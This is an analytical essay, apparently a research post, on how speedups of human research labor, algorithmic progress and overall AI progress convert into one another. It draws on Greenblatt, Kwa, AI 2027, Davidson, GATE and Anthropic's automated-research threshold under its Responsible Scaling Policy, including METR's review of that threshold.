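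Another objection is that growth in experiment compute causes most algorithmic progress. The main model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* leaves out labor and makes the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency proportional, in the long run, to the growth rate of experiment compute. If the growth of all compute halved, total progress would halve too, including the part usually attributed to algorithms. An appendix adds human labor. With a labor exponent of 0.55 and a return to research of 1, each doubling of both kinds of compute eventually raises effective compute by 1.45 doublings, and each doubling of labor raises it by 0.55 doublings.

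This would be a serious problem for anyone who used the algorithmic share to predict what happens if chip supplies stop growing. It matters less for the overall multiplier, which compares a company's progress with and without AI help, given the same compute growth. However, if experiment compute were the only input that mattered, the algorithmic and overall multipliers would both be 1, whatever the algorithmic share.

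Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that compute is an important driver of progress but deny that it dominates. They point out that AI companies pay their top researchers very large sums, which would be odd if people mattered little. They add that models have kept improving at a fixed level of compute, though they concede that some of this improvement comes from distillation.

### What Anthropic's threshold measures

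Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages risks as its models become more capable, includes a multiplier on overall AI progress. Under version 3.1, a model crosses the threshold for automated research if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace, for reasons related to the automation of AI research. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic paraphrases the second condition as fitting two years of AI research progress into one.

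Only acceleration caused by AI counts toward Anthropic's doubling threshold, because the company wants to detect the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development. If the threshold were based on the company's total pace of progress, Anthropic could also cross it by adding staff and chips.

Kwa gives an example of how much this leaves out. Suppose that a company's compute grows eightfold over the next two years, while AI raises its labor multiplier to 3.52. With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the speedup of algorithmic research is

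8^0.45 × 3.52^0.55 = 2.55 × 2.00 = 5.1

The company would have bought the chips anyway, so AI is responsible only for the factor of 2. Research would run 5.1 times as fast as with today's compute and no AI, but the company would only just have reached a doubling due to AI. Algorithmic progress would speed up by less than 5.1x because ideas get harder to find. Still, people who worry about how soon dangerous capabilities arrive should care about the total pace as well as AI's contribution to it.

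### How much labor a doubling takes

Published estimates of the labor multiplier needed for a doubling differ by more than a factor of ten.

| Estimate | Labor multiplier | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | About 3.5x | Algorithmic research |
| Greenblatt | About 5.3x | Overall progress |
| AI Futures Model, as Greenblatt reports it | About 8x | Overall progress |
| Anthropic | About 40x (ten times the surveyed 4x) | Overall progress |

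Kwa takes his exponents from Greenblatt, so the two don't disagree about how research works. With those exponents, doubling the pace of algorithmic research takes a multiplier of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. But Kwa's calculation leaves out the growth of training compute. If algorithmic research accounts for two thirds of overall progress, doubling its pace makes overall progress only 1.67 times as fast. Since Anthropic's condition concerns the pace of AI progress, Greenblatt's 5.3x is the better estimate of what it would take to meet it.

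A slightly lower algorithmic share could explain the AI Futures Model's higher figure. With Greenblatt's exponent, a share of 47% would raise the requirement from 5.3x to 8x. The two models also differ in other constants, so this may not be the reason.

Anthropic's figure is much harder to explain. In the Mythos card, the company combines the uplift its staff reported with its estimates of how progress responds to researcher output, and gets an overall multiplier below 2. It says that reaching 2 would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Greenblatt is very skeptical. His formula would turn a labor multiplier of 40 into an overall multiplier of about 5.4, although he doesn't trust it beyond about 30x. He suggests that Anthropic may have its own model, which it should publish or let outsiders review. He also considers that Anthropic may only mean that its survey will show about 40x when progress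 has doubled.

A lower labor exponent could account for the gap. If the exponent is 0.3, which Greenblatt considers somewhat plausible, and algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress, doubling the pace of overall progress takes a labor multiplier of 39.

Diminishing returns, which Greenblatt's formula leaves out, could also account for it. Anthropic mentions them as one reason why a doubling would take so much, and its threshold of two years of progress in one applies to a whole year. In the illustrative laboratory, research effort would double twice a year without AI, and ideas get harder to find at a matching rate. If AI suddenly gives the laboratory a constant algorithmic multiplier of M, its algorithms become 1 + 3M times as efficient over the next year. Two years of its normal progress is six doublings of effective compute. Training compute supplies one of them during the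 year, so algorithms have to supply the other five by becoming 32 times as efficient. This requires an M of about 10 throughout the year, instead of 2.5, and a labor multiplier of about 70.

The phrase "2x overall progress" can therefore mean either doubling the current rate of progress or fitting two years of progress into one. A labor multiplier of 5.3 might be enough for the first but far too low for the second. The policy's wording, about doubling the pace, is closer to the first, but Kwa quotes an Anthropic statement that the doubling must be "sustained", which is closer to the second.

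### Measuring the pace with a capability index

Anthropic can't observe an overall multiplier directly, so it looks for changes in how fast its models improve, using its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates the difficulty of every benchmark and the capability of every model on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

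The company plots the scores of its successive best models against time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. For Mythos Preview, this ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models marked the break between the two lines. With the latest break, the second line covers little more than Mythos Preview itself. The model's score was also very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result.

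Faster growth in AI capabilities doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined, including its own index and METR's time horizon. Two separate trends fit all three best, with reasoning models improving about two to three times as fast as earlier models. The new training method behind reasoning models could explain this on its own. The three measures also concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so the acceleration may not be general. The fourth measure, from a test in which models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

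A steady slope is also hard to interpret, because AI may be speeding up research only enough to offset a slowdown that would otherwise have occurred as ideas got harder to find or training compute stopped growing. Anthropic argues that if it detects no acceleration in its models' capabilities, it can be reasonably sure that AI isn't accelerating its research, so the index can at least rule the threshold out. This doesn't follow if AI is offsetting such a slowdown.

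The slope also reflects past research, which went into the latest model and was done with the help of earlier ones. Anthropic used this to argue that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, because even if AI had caused the change in slope, earlier models were responsible. Greenblatt objects that this seems backward, because if weaker models had already produced a large acceleration, one would expect a stronger model to produce a larger one.

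### Anthropic's findings in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because Anthropic's models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests.

The tests had not become more useful by April. One task measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic considers a 4x speedup equivalent to four to eight hours of human work, and Mythos Preview achieved 52x. Anthropic relied instead on its experience of using the model. It judged that Mythos didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, and that a model that couldn't replace them was unlikely to double the pace of progress. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the company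 already had a substitute for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought there was a 50% chance that it would have one after three months of work on the surrounding software.

Anthropic also had to explain why the slope had risen. It interviewed the people behind the advances that had improved Mythos and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them make those advances. This is the most direct evidence it offered, but it kept the details confidential. It also investigated several early claims that Mythos had made a major research contribution by itself. In some cases, the model had carried out an approach that a person had specified, and in others it was unclear who deserved the credit. Anthropic decided that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. In July, it reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5, which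 it described as comparable to Claude Mythos 5 in AI research and not close to replacing Anthropic's staff.

METR investigated Anthropic's research for 11 weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and published its report on November 5. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

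According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, the estimate rose from about 1.7x in an earlier system card to 1.9x after the addition of recent unreleased internal models. From public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress was otherwise unchanged.

A slope that is 1.9 times as steep, mostly because of AI, is consistent with AI having sped up progress by either less or more than a factor of two. If the rate before October 2025 was 1, it has been 1.9 since then, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused just over half of the increase, the rate without AI would now be about 1.45, and the overall multiplier would be 1.9/1.45, or about 1.3. If AI caused all of it, the multiplier would be 1.9. It would be higher still if AI was already helping before October 2025. For example, a multiplier of 1.1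 in the earlier period would raise the 1.9 to about 2.1. The multiplier could also be above 2 if progress would have slowed without AI. METR found that AI's contribution has been growing, so the current multiplier is probably higher than the average since October 2025.

Some of the increase might also reflect the earlier switch to reasoning models. According to the thezvi commentary, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, before those models appeared, so the earlier slope probably includes some months of the older, slower trend. METR had access to internal evidence that may settle this, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

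Ajeya Cotra of METR, commenting on her colleagues' work, said that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. Anthropic did not take a position on whether it had. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a report in the following weeks on where the company stood against its policy. He defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

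METR's figures also allow a rough test of the conversions from labor to overall progress. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5. If 12x were a serial labor acceleration, Greenblatt's formula would give an overall multiplier of about 2.9, just above METR's whole interval for the change in slope. An exponent of 0.3 would give about 1.7. So either the staff are overstating their serial acceleration, as earlier surveys suggest, or extra labor helps less than Greenblatt thinks. The comparison is loose, because the 12x applies to the newest model and the slope to a year of research with weaker ones. Anthropic estimated in April that uplift would have to increase another tenfold before overall progress doubled in speed. Reported uplift has only tripled since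 then, so an overall multiplier near 2 would also count against that estimate.

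## Converting the fraction of tasks automated into a speedup

Many forecasts of AI progress start from the task fraction, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, usually weighted by the time people spent on them before AI. As AI improves and this fraction rises, people hand over more tasks and spend their time on the rest, so the same staff get more research done. A task fraction therefore implies a labor multiplier. Converting that multiplier into a speedup of algorithmic progress, or of AI progress as a whole, takes the same further steps as for any other labor multiplier.

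### Amdahl's bound

Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours of human work, and AI takes over the tasks that filled 90 of them. If AI does these tasks almost instantly and nobody has to check the results, the project takes ten hours, so the staff can finish ten projects in the time they used to spend on one. More generally, if AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast as people did, then

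labor multiplier = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

As s grows, the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − f), the limit known as Amdahl's law, so beyond a certain point faster AI hardly helps. If coding is half of the job, making it eight times as fast gives a multiplier of 1.8, and making it infinitely fast gives only 2.

Tasks have to be weighted by the hours people spent on them before AI. People spend no time on tasks they have fully handed over, so a fraction measured in today's hours would be close to zero no matter how much work AI had taken over. Counting tasks instead of hours can also mislead. If AI can do nine tasks out of ten but the tenth used to take half of everyone's time, f is 50% and the labor multiplier is at most 2.

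The bound also assumes that automated tasks take almost no time. If people spend a tenth as long checking AI's work as they once spent doing it themselves, s is effectively 10, and automating 90% of the work gives a 5.3x speedup instead of 10x.

Staff must also be able to move to the remaining tasks. If a company automated 90% of its research and dismissed 90% of its researchers, it would do the same research as before with fewer people, and its labor multiplier would not speed up that research.

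Finally, the bound assumes fixed proportions, meaning that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before.

Waiting for experiments doesn't belong in f, because the conversion from labor to algorithmic progress already accounts for it. Treating waiting time as a task that AI can't do and then applying the conversion would count the compute bottleneck twice.

### From 90% automation to faster progress

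The table applies Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 and then the illustrative laboratory's algorithmic share of two thirds.

| Task fraction | Labor multiplier (at most) | Algorithmic multiplier | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3x | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 50% | 2x | 1.5x | 1.3x |
| 80% | 5x | 2.4x | 1.9x |
| 90% | 10x | 3.5x | 2.7x |
| 95% | 20x | 5.2x | 3.8x |

Automating 90% of research tasks thus multiplies research labor by at most 10, which makes algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast and AI progress overall about 2.7 times as fast. The last tasks automated matter most, since going from 90% to 95% doubles the labor multiplier, while going from 0% to 25% raises it by only a third.

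These figures treat the result as serial labor acceleration. That makes sense if AI takes over nine tenths of each researcher's work, so that everyone finishes ten times as fast. It makes less sense if AI takes over nine out of ten specialties and all the staff move into the tenth. That would be like having ten times as many people in that specialty, which, with a harsh parallelization penalty (p = 0.4), is equivalent to only a 2.5x serial speedup. Algorithms would then improve 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress would be 1.4 times as fast.

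When starting from a speedup, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and underestimate the fraction of tasks automated. AI 2027 gives its superhuman coder an algorithmic multiplier of 5. With an exponent of 0.55, a fivefold speedup of algorithmic progress takes 5^(1/0.55), or about 19x labor, which requires automating about 95% of tasks. The fraction is 90% with an exponent of 0.7 and 99.5% with an exponent of 0.3. Setting 1/(1 − f) equal to 5 gives only 80%, which would multiply labor by 5 but speed up algorithmic progress by less.

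*When Decades Become Days*, a 2025 commentary on AI 2027, reaches the same conclusion without a formula. It argues that automating 80% of an engineer's work would produce much less than a fivefold speedup, because progress also depends on chips and data. For a fivefold speedup, AI would have to automate much more than 80% of the work or contribute in some other way, such as choosing better experiments than today's experts do.

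### Tasks that can substitute for one another

If tasks can partly substitute for one another, the speedup can exceed 1/(1 − f), because doing more of the automated tasks can reduce the time people spend on the rest. Suppose AI can write and run any amount of analysis code but can't interpret the results. A team might have it analyze every experiment in several independent ways, so that a person needs less time to decide whether to believe the result.

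The CES formula that economists use for labor and compute can also describe this. If all tasks have equal weight, people divide their time evenly among the tasks that AI can't do, AI does an unlimited amount of the others, and ρ is below zero, then

labor multiplier = (1 − f)^(1/ρ − 1)

When ρ is extremely negative, tasks can't substitute for one another and the formula becomes 1/(1 − f). According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 note by Kwa, the AI Futures Model uses a ρ of about −2 for coding tasks, which Kwa calls very weak substitution. Even this much substitution means that automating half of the tasks gives up to 2.8x labor instead of 2x, and automating 90% gives up to 32x instead of 10x. A fivefold speedup of algorithmic progress would then require automating about 86% of tasks instead of 95%.

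The higher figures require AI to do far more of the automated tasks than research needed before automation. If AI did only ten times the earlier amount, automating 90% of tasks would give exactly 10x labor for any ρ.

With Cobb-Douglas, where ρ is zero, the labor multiplier has no limit. If coding is half of the job and becomes 100 times as fast, Cobb-Douglas gives 10x labor, while fixed proportions give just under 2x. The labor multiplier therefore depends on how well tasks can replace each other as well as on the fraction automated, and there is little direct evidence about how well they can in AI research.

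### Where three models use the task fraction

The same percentage can mean different things in different models, because they don't all count research tasks.

| Model | Tasks counted | What automation speeds up | Where compute enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Cognitive tasks, by economic value in 2020 | Software research, hardware research and the economy | Training AI and running enough copies of it |
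| GATE | Labor tasks across the economy | Production, which pays for more AI investment | Training AI and running it |
| Kwa | AI research tasks | Research labor | Experiments and the capability of the best AI |

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how long it would take to go from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily automate all of them. A task counts as readily automatable only if automating it would be profitable, companies could make the necessary changes within a year, and there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. His best guess was that training AI able to do every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do 20% of them, though he found anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

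His model uses CES formulas to convert the automated share of tasks into faster software research, faster hardware research and economic growth. It then multiplies software quality by the compute a dollar buys and by spending on the largest training run to get effective compute, which determines how many tasks AI can do next. The model therefore includes growth in training compute after AI has sped up software research, as one does when converting an algorithmic multiplier into an overall one.

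With Davidson's best-guess inputs, going from 20% to 100% takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with any of this and about five years if it does, an average overall speedup of 2.4x. That figure includes AI's help in designing chips and in making the economy rich enough to buy more of them, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.7x in the illustrative laboratory, where compute grows at the same rate with or without AI.

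Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is mainly a model of the economy. Training compute and the compute used to run AI determine what share of labor tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available for each. In the model's two extreme cases, the people AI replaces either all move smoothly to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce permanently. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, automation multiplies output by the full 1/(1 − f) in the first case and doesn't increase it in the second.

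Automation in *GATE* raises economic output, and the economy invests part of that output in chips and in software and hardware research. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that software research then depends on investment, and better software doesn't directly supply more research labor. They prefer Davidson's approach, in which better software does supply it directly. GATE's tasks are those of the whole economy, so automating 50% of them doesn't imply that AI researchers are twice as productive. The result also depends on how far software can improve. GATE's default limit is 10,000 times today's efficiency, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model.

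Kwa's model counts only AI research tasks. He built it as a simpler alternative to the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters instead of 33. In his notation, S is algorithmic efficiency, L is human labor and C is compute:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

People work only on tasks that AI can't do, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f) of labor instead of L. Kwa assumes that AI is never the bottleneck on the tasks it has automated. C^ζ represents compute's contribution to research, so a labor multiplier of 10 doesn't make research ten times as fast. Compute also affects f, which depends on effective compute, C × S, and approaches 100% without reaching it.

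Kwa's parameter ranges imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 90% automation multiplies the rate of algorithmic progress by 1.2 to 2.2. This is far below the 3.5x in the table above, mainly because Kwa treats 1/(1 − f) as a parallel multiplier, while Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 applies to serial labor. Multiplying that exponent by 0.4, a harsh parallelization penalty, gives 0.22, which is close to the middle of Kwa's range. The two models may therefore rest on similar assumptions about how research works, even though they produce different speedups for the same f.

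In the model, the labor multiplier minus one equals f/(1 − f), where f is the fraction of research tasks AI has automated. This ratio is 1 when f is 50%. Each time effective compute grows by a certain factor, the ratio becomes about 2.7 times as large, so the first such step raises f to 73%. Kwa's guesses for this factor range from 4.5 to 67. Getting from 50% to 95% takes three steps, which requires between 90 and 300,000 times as much effective compute. The two parameters that most affect his forecast are how easily better AI turns into more automation and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

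His median forecast is that AI will have automated 99% of AI research by 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times today's in most of his simulations. Automation alone can't explain that increase, since even 99% automation multiplies output by at most five in this model. Compute growth contributes more to it than labor does.

### How 1.6x became 37.5%

In a public exchange with Lifland, Kwa used the formula in reverse to estimate the fraction of tasks automated from the uplift. He took the AI Futures Model's median uplift for the beginning of 2026, which the group's website gave as 1.6x. If 1/(1 − f) is 1.6, then f is 37.5%. He assumed that AI had automated at most 20% of tasks a year earlier and argued that such a fast rise counted against forecasts in which coding automation takes until the late 2040s.

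Lifland asked where the 1.6 came from, and Kwa quoted the website, which likened the effect of AI to having 1.6 times as many software engineers. Lifland replied that the figure was out of date and should have been 1.8, and that it was a parallel uplift. The model's serial uplift is the square root of its parallel uplift. Kwa answered that he had also meant a parallel uplift, because labor in his own model still goes through a further step with diminishing returns.

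So Kwa had not confused serial with parallel labor, but the exchange shows that the mistake is easy to make. The corrected 1.8x gives an f of 44%, while using its serial equivalent, 1.34x, in the same formula would give 25%.

Kwa's conversion also combines the 1.8x figure for coding with an f that covers all AI research. If coding is half of the work and AI helps with nothing else, automating 44% of coding automates only 22% of research, which gives a labor multiplier of about 1.3.

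More generally, Lifland thought there was too little evidence about current uplift, or its trend, to narrow forecasts as much as Kwa hoped. A task fraction inferred from uplift has the same weakness, because it only restates the uplift.

### The Amdahl objection to AI 2027

The 2025 essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* uses Amdahl's law to question AI 2027's multipliers, which rise from 5 for the superhuman coder to 2,000 for artificial superintelligence. Besides coding, AI research includes collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and checking safety. The essay predicts that some of these activities will be harder to automate than others, which would limit the speedup. If research requires its tasks in fixed proportions, even a labor multiplier of 2,000 would leave people with at most 0.05% of their old work, or about one hour a year for someone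 who works 2,000 hours.

Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated the objection. They imagine an AI that is far better than people at choosing experiments but worse at carrying them out. In their example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI doesn't make it faster, so by Amdahl's law the labor multiplier can't be more than 2. But if the AI picks much better experiments, algorithms could still improve more than twice as fast.

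Better research taste multiplies the value of every experiment, as in the AI Futures Model, while Amdahl's law limits only the number of experiments. The fraction of tasks automated leaves out gains in taste because it measures how much human work AI replaces, not whether AI does that work better than people would.

The essay's author was not convinced, because not every activity in AI research multiplies the value of all the others, so being very good at one won't always make up for being slow at another. The author also expects choosing experiments to be a relatively advanced skill, which AI will acquire well after it can run them.

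That second point seriously weakens the reply as a defense of the 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect coding to be easier to automate than choosing experiments, so their imaginary AI has roughly the opposite skills to a superhuman coder. If coding is half of the job, automating all of it at most doubles labor under fixed proportions, and doubling labor makes algorithms improve only about 1.5 times as fast. The rest of the 5x has to come from using compute better. Such savings are plausible, and with them a fivefold speedup doesn't strictly require 95% automation. But the evidence for them is Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of estimated savings, and the reply about choosing experiments doesn't add to it.

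The objection is weaker for the later milestones. In the discussion that followed the essay, its author imagined 200 research activities, ten of which AI could not help with. If those ten made up 1% of the work, the speedup could not exceed 100x. Greenblatt replied that a superhuman AI researcher, by definition, can do every activity at least as well as people and 30 times as fast. If AI did the other 99% of the work instantly, the labor multiplier could reach 1/(0.01/30), or 3,000.

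The author accepted this in a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, and withdrew the expectation that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. If a milestone requires AI to be good at every activity, the ones that are hard to automate delay the milestone itself rather than the progress after it. The author therefore considered lengthening their estimates of the time needed to reach the milestones. They still doubted that AI could get 25 or 2,000 times as much progress from a fairly fixed supply of compute, human data and expert help, but that doubt concerns bottlenecks outside research labor.

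Amdahl's law is therefore most useful while AI does some research tasks well and others badly. It is of little use once research is fully automated, because no human task remains to delay the others.

### Reported shares of code and research

AI companies sometimes publish percentages that look like task fractions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Google's parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of Google's new code. This is a share of code rather than working time, and it describes the code Google writes now rather than the code it would have written without AI. It would therefore be wrong to put the 50% into Amdahl's formula and conclude that Google's engineers are twice as productive.

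Anthropic's eightfold growth in code output by the second quarter of 2026 shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the company's contributors still wrote as much code by hand as before and AI wrote the rest. AI's share would be 87.5%, although it had taken over none of the old work. Amdahl's formula would turn that share into a labor multiplier of 8, which is just the growth in code. Kwa estimated a labor multiplier of about 2.5 from the same growth. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, f would be only about 50% even if AI wrote all of the code with no supervision.

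For the ten-person team from the discussion of labor speedups, three measures of how much AI automated imply different multipliers. AI wrote 95% of the team's code, which would imply a multiplier of 20. It also saved 78% of the hours that the team's current work would have taken, which implies 4.5, the same as the acceleration of current work. But the f in Amdahl's law is the share of the old working week filled by tasks that AI has taken over. That share was only 50%, so under fixed proportions the labor multiplier can't exceed 2.

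A company might also report the share of its research that AI "led". If AI led a quarter of all projects without help, and those projects would otherwise have taken a quarter of people's research time, the labor multiplier would be at most 1.33. In practice, people may still choose the question, supply ideas and check the results. AI may also get the shorter projects, or ones that nobody would otherwise have done. Any of these would lower the multiplier. But AI may also do many of the tasks in projects that people lead, and the reported share wouldn't include that work.

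Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organization GovAI, propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. The metric closest to the fraction of tasks automated is a record of how researchers divide their time, which software could collect by classifying what is on their screens. The record would separate time spent on activities such as coding and designing experiments from time spent instructing AI and reviewing its work.

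Such a record could be used to estimate a labor multiplier. Under fixed proportions, research output rises as much as the time people spend on the tasks AI can't do:

labor multiplier = share of time on those tasks now / share of time on them before AI

If these tasks used to take 50% of the week and now take 80%, with the other 20% going to supervising AI, the multiplier is 1.6. The calculation fails if people's time shifts for other reasons, such as a change in the company's priorities. Chan and colleagues list this among the metric's weaknesses. The calculation also doesn't capture improvements in which experiments people choose to run.

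Their other metrics measure f less directly. In staff surveys, people may forget to report gains from tasks they no longer think of as part of their job. The number of researchers might fall as AI takes over more work, but it could also rise, because people become more valuable while the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Compute's share of research spending should rise with automation, but it would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments.

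Kwa suggests estimating f from transcripts of people using coding agents. One automated judge would decide whether the agent succeeded, and another would estimate how long the task would have taken a person. This would measure AI's success on tasks that people now choose to give it. Calculating f also requires knowing what share of the working week such tasks took before AI, and a company that didn't record this at the time would have to rely on its staff's memory.

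## How mixing the three speedups distorts forecasts

Suppose a forecaster hears that AI has made research at the illustrative laboratory "4x faster" and wants to predict how much the laboratory's effective compute will grow in a year. Without AI, effective compute would double three times in that year, twice from better algorithms and once from more training compute.

If the 4x is a labor multiplier, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast (using Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55) and contribute about 4.3 doublings. Training compute still contributes one, for a total of about 5.3. If the 4x is an algorithmic multiplier, algorithms contribute eight doublings and the total is nine. If it is an overall multiplier, the three doublings become 12.

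| What "4x faster" means | Doublings a year | Growth in a year | Time to grow about 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 3 | 8x | 3.3 years |
| Labor | 5.3 | 39x | 1.9 years |
| Algorithmic progress | 9 | 512x | 1.1 years |
| Overall progress | 12 | 4,096x | 10 months |

The growth figures differ by a factor of about 100, which exaggerates the effect of mixing the speedups. If each doubling of effective compute raises capability by about the same amount, the total gain is roughly proportional to the number of doublings, and the highest number is only 2.3 times the lowest.

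The table's figures also hold only if the faster rate lasts all year. If the speedup is 4x only at the start of the year, and ideas get harder to find as quickly as in the earlier example, effective compute grows about 15x on the labor reading, 26x on the algorithmic reading and 35x on the overall reading. Forecasters therefore need to know how long a speedup lasts as well as what it applies to.

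Confusing the multipliers can also make a forecast too slow. If AI doubles the laboratory's overall rate of progress, its effective compute grows 64x in a year. A forecaster who mistakes the 2x for a labor multiplier would calculate that algorithms improve 1.46 times as fast and that overall progress speeds up by only 1.3x, which gives growth of about 15x. The same mistake with Anthropic's doubling threshold would lead a forecaster to greatly underestimate how much staff productivity must rise to meet it.

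### Dividing human-only years by the wrong multiplier

AI 2027's takeoff forecast divides the time people would need to do a piece of research by a multiplier. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people would need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. At a constant algorithmic multiplier of 5, this takes about 10 months. If 5 were a labor multiplier, algorithms would improve only 2.4 times as fast, and the same research would take about 20 months. If 5 were an overall multiplier and algorithms accounted for two thirds of overall progress, the algorithmic multiplier would be 7, and the research would take about 7 months.

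Only the algorithmic multiplier fits these human-only years, because those years exclude growth in compute. But a forecaster who knows that experiments limit research could easily decide that 5x is too optimistic, apply the labor exponent to it to be cautious, and get 1.65 years. This would count compute bottlenecks twice, since Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier already includes them.

The mistake gets larger at later milestones. With Kokotajlo and Lifland's multipliers and median human-only times, and ignoring the chance that the first gap is zero, getting from the superhuman coder to artificial superintelligence takes about ten months. If one treated all of their multipliers as labor multipliers, it would take about 5.6 years. (Greenblatt doesn't trust his formula for such large multipliers, so this only illustrates the size of the error.)

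### Counting compute growth twice

An overall multiplier already includes growth in training compute. If AI doubles the laboratory's overall progress from three doublings a year to six, one of those six comes from training compute. A forecaster who then adds another doubling for larger training runs gets seven, or growth of 128x instead of 64x. The mistake adds one doubling a year at any multiplier, so the relative error is largest when AI helps least. It overstates the pace by 17% at an overall multiplier of 2 and by 8% at 4.

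The simulation behind AI 2027's timelines forecast avoids this. Lifland and Jurkovic measure the distance to a superhuman coder in months of AI progress at the 2024 rate, and they assume that half of the progress in 2024 came from algorithms and half from compute. The blogger titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, explains how the code combines the two. It moves forward one day at a time, and for each day it calculates

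total rate = (algorithmic rate + compute rate) / 2

If algorithms and compute each account for half of overall progress, the overall rate is the average of their two rates, both measured relative to 2024. The algorithmic rate rises as AI improves, while the compute rate stays at 1 because AI research assistance doesn't bring in more chips. When the algorithmic rate is 5, the overall rate is 3, so 30 months of progress at the 2024 rate take ten months. Applying the 5x to all progress would shorten this to six months.

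Compute growth may also slow down. Lifland and Jurkovic assume that its rate halves in 2029, and that the human contribution to algorithmic progress halves from about 2028 because companies hire more slowly. They are unsure how a smaller human contribution would combine with AI. An algorithmic rate of 5 would fall to 2.5 if AI multiplies what people do, or to 4.5 if AI's contribution adds to theirs, so they take the geometric mean, about 3.4. With a compute rate of 0.5, the same AI multiplier of 5 then produces total progress at about 1.9 times the 2024 pace, compared with three times before these slowdowns.

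The takeoff forecast uses the same kind of multiplier but doesn't average it with a compute rate, because its human-only years exclude compute growth. Averaging would cut the 5x multiplier to 3x, and the four human-only years of progress would take 1.3 calendar years instead of 0.8. So a forecaster has to check which kinds of progress are included in the years being converted before choosing a formula.

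In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic reported a bug in how the timelines simulation calculated the algorithmic rate. They had meant only the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially, but the code made the whole multiplier grow exponentially. In their example, the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 at a superhuman coder. Halfway there it should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The simulation averages the algorithmic rate with compute, which reduces the error somewhat, giving a total rate of 2.03 instead of 1.43. The bug still changed their median forecast by about nine months.

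The algorithmic share had less effect. When Lifland raised the starting share from 50% to 55% in May 2025, the median moved one month earlier in the simpler timelines model and three months earlier in the more detailed one.

### Using a baseline that already includes AI help

Suppose AI already makes the laboratory's algorithms improve 1.3 times as fast as they would without it, so an outside observer sees 2.6 doublings a year from algorithms instead of 2. If a future AI has an algorithmic multiplier of 5, measured against no AI help, the right forecast is 5 × 2, or ten doublings a year from algorithms. Applying the multiplier to the observed trend gives 13, which is 30% too many. A forecaster who starts from the observed trend should multiply it by 5/1.3, or about 3.8.

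Adding the one doubling from training compute gives 11 doublings a year in the correct forecast and 14 in the mistaken one. After a year, effective compute is eight times as high in the mistaken forecast as in the correct one.

AI Futures Project corrected a related problem in August 2026, when it dropped the AI Futures Model's assumption that AI is not yet speeding up progress. The group had assumed this because a world without AI help is easier to simulate.

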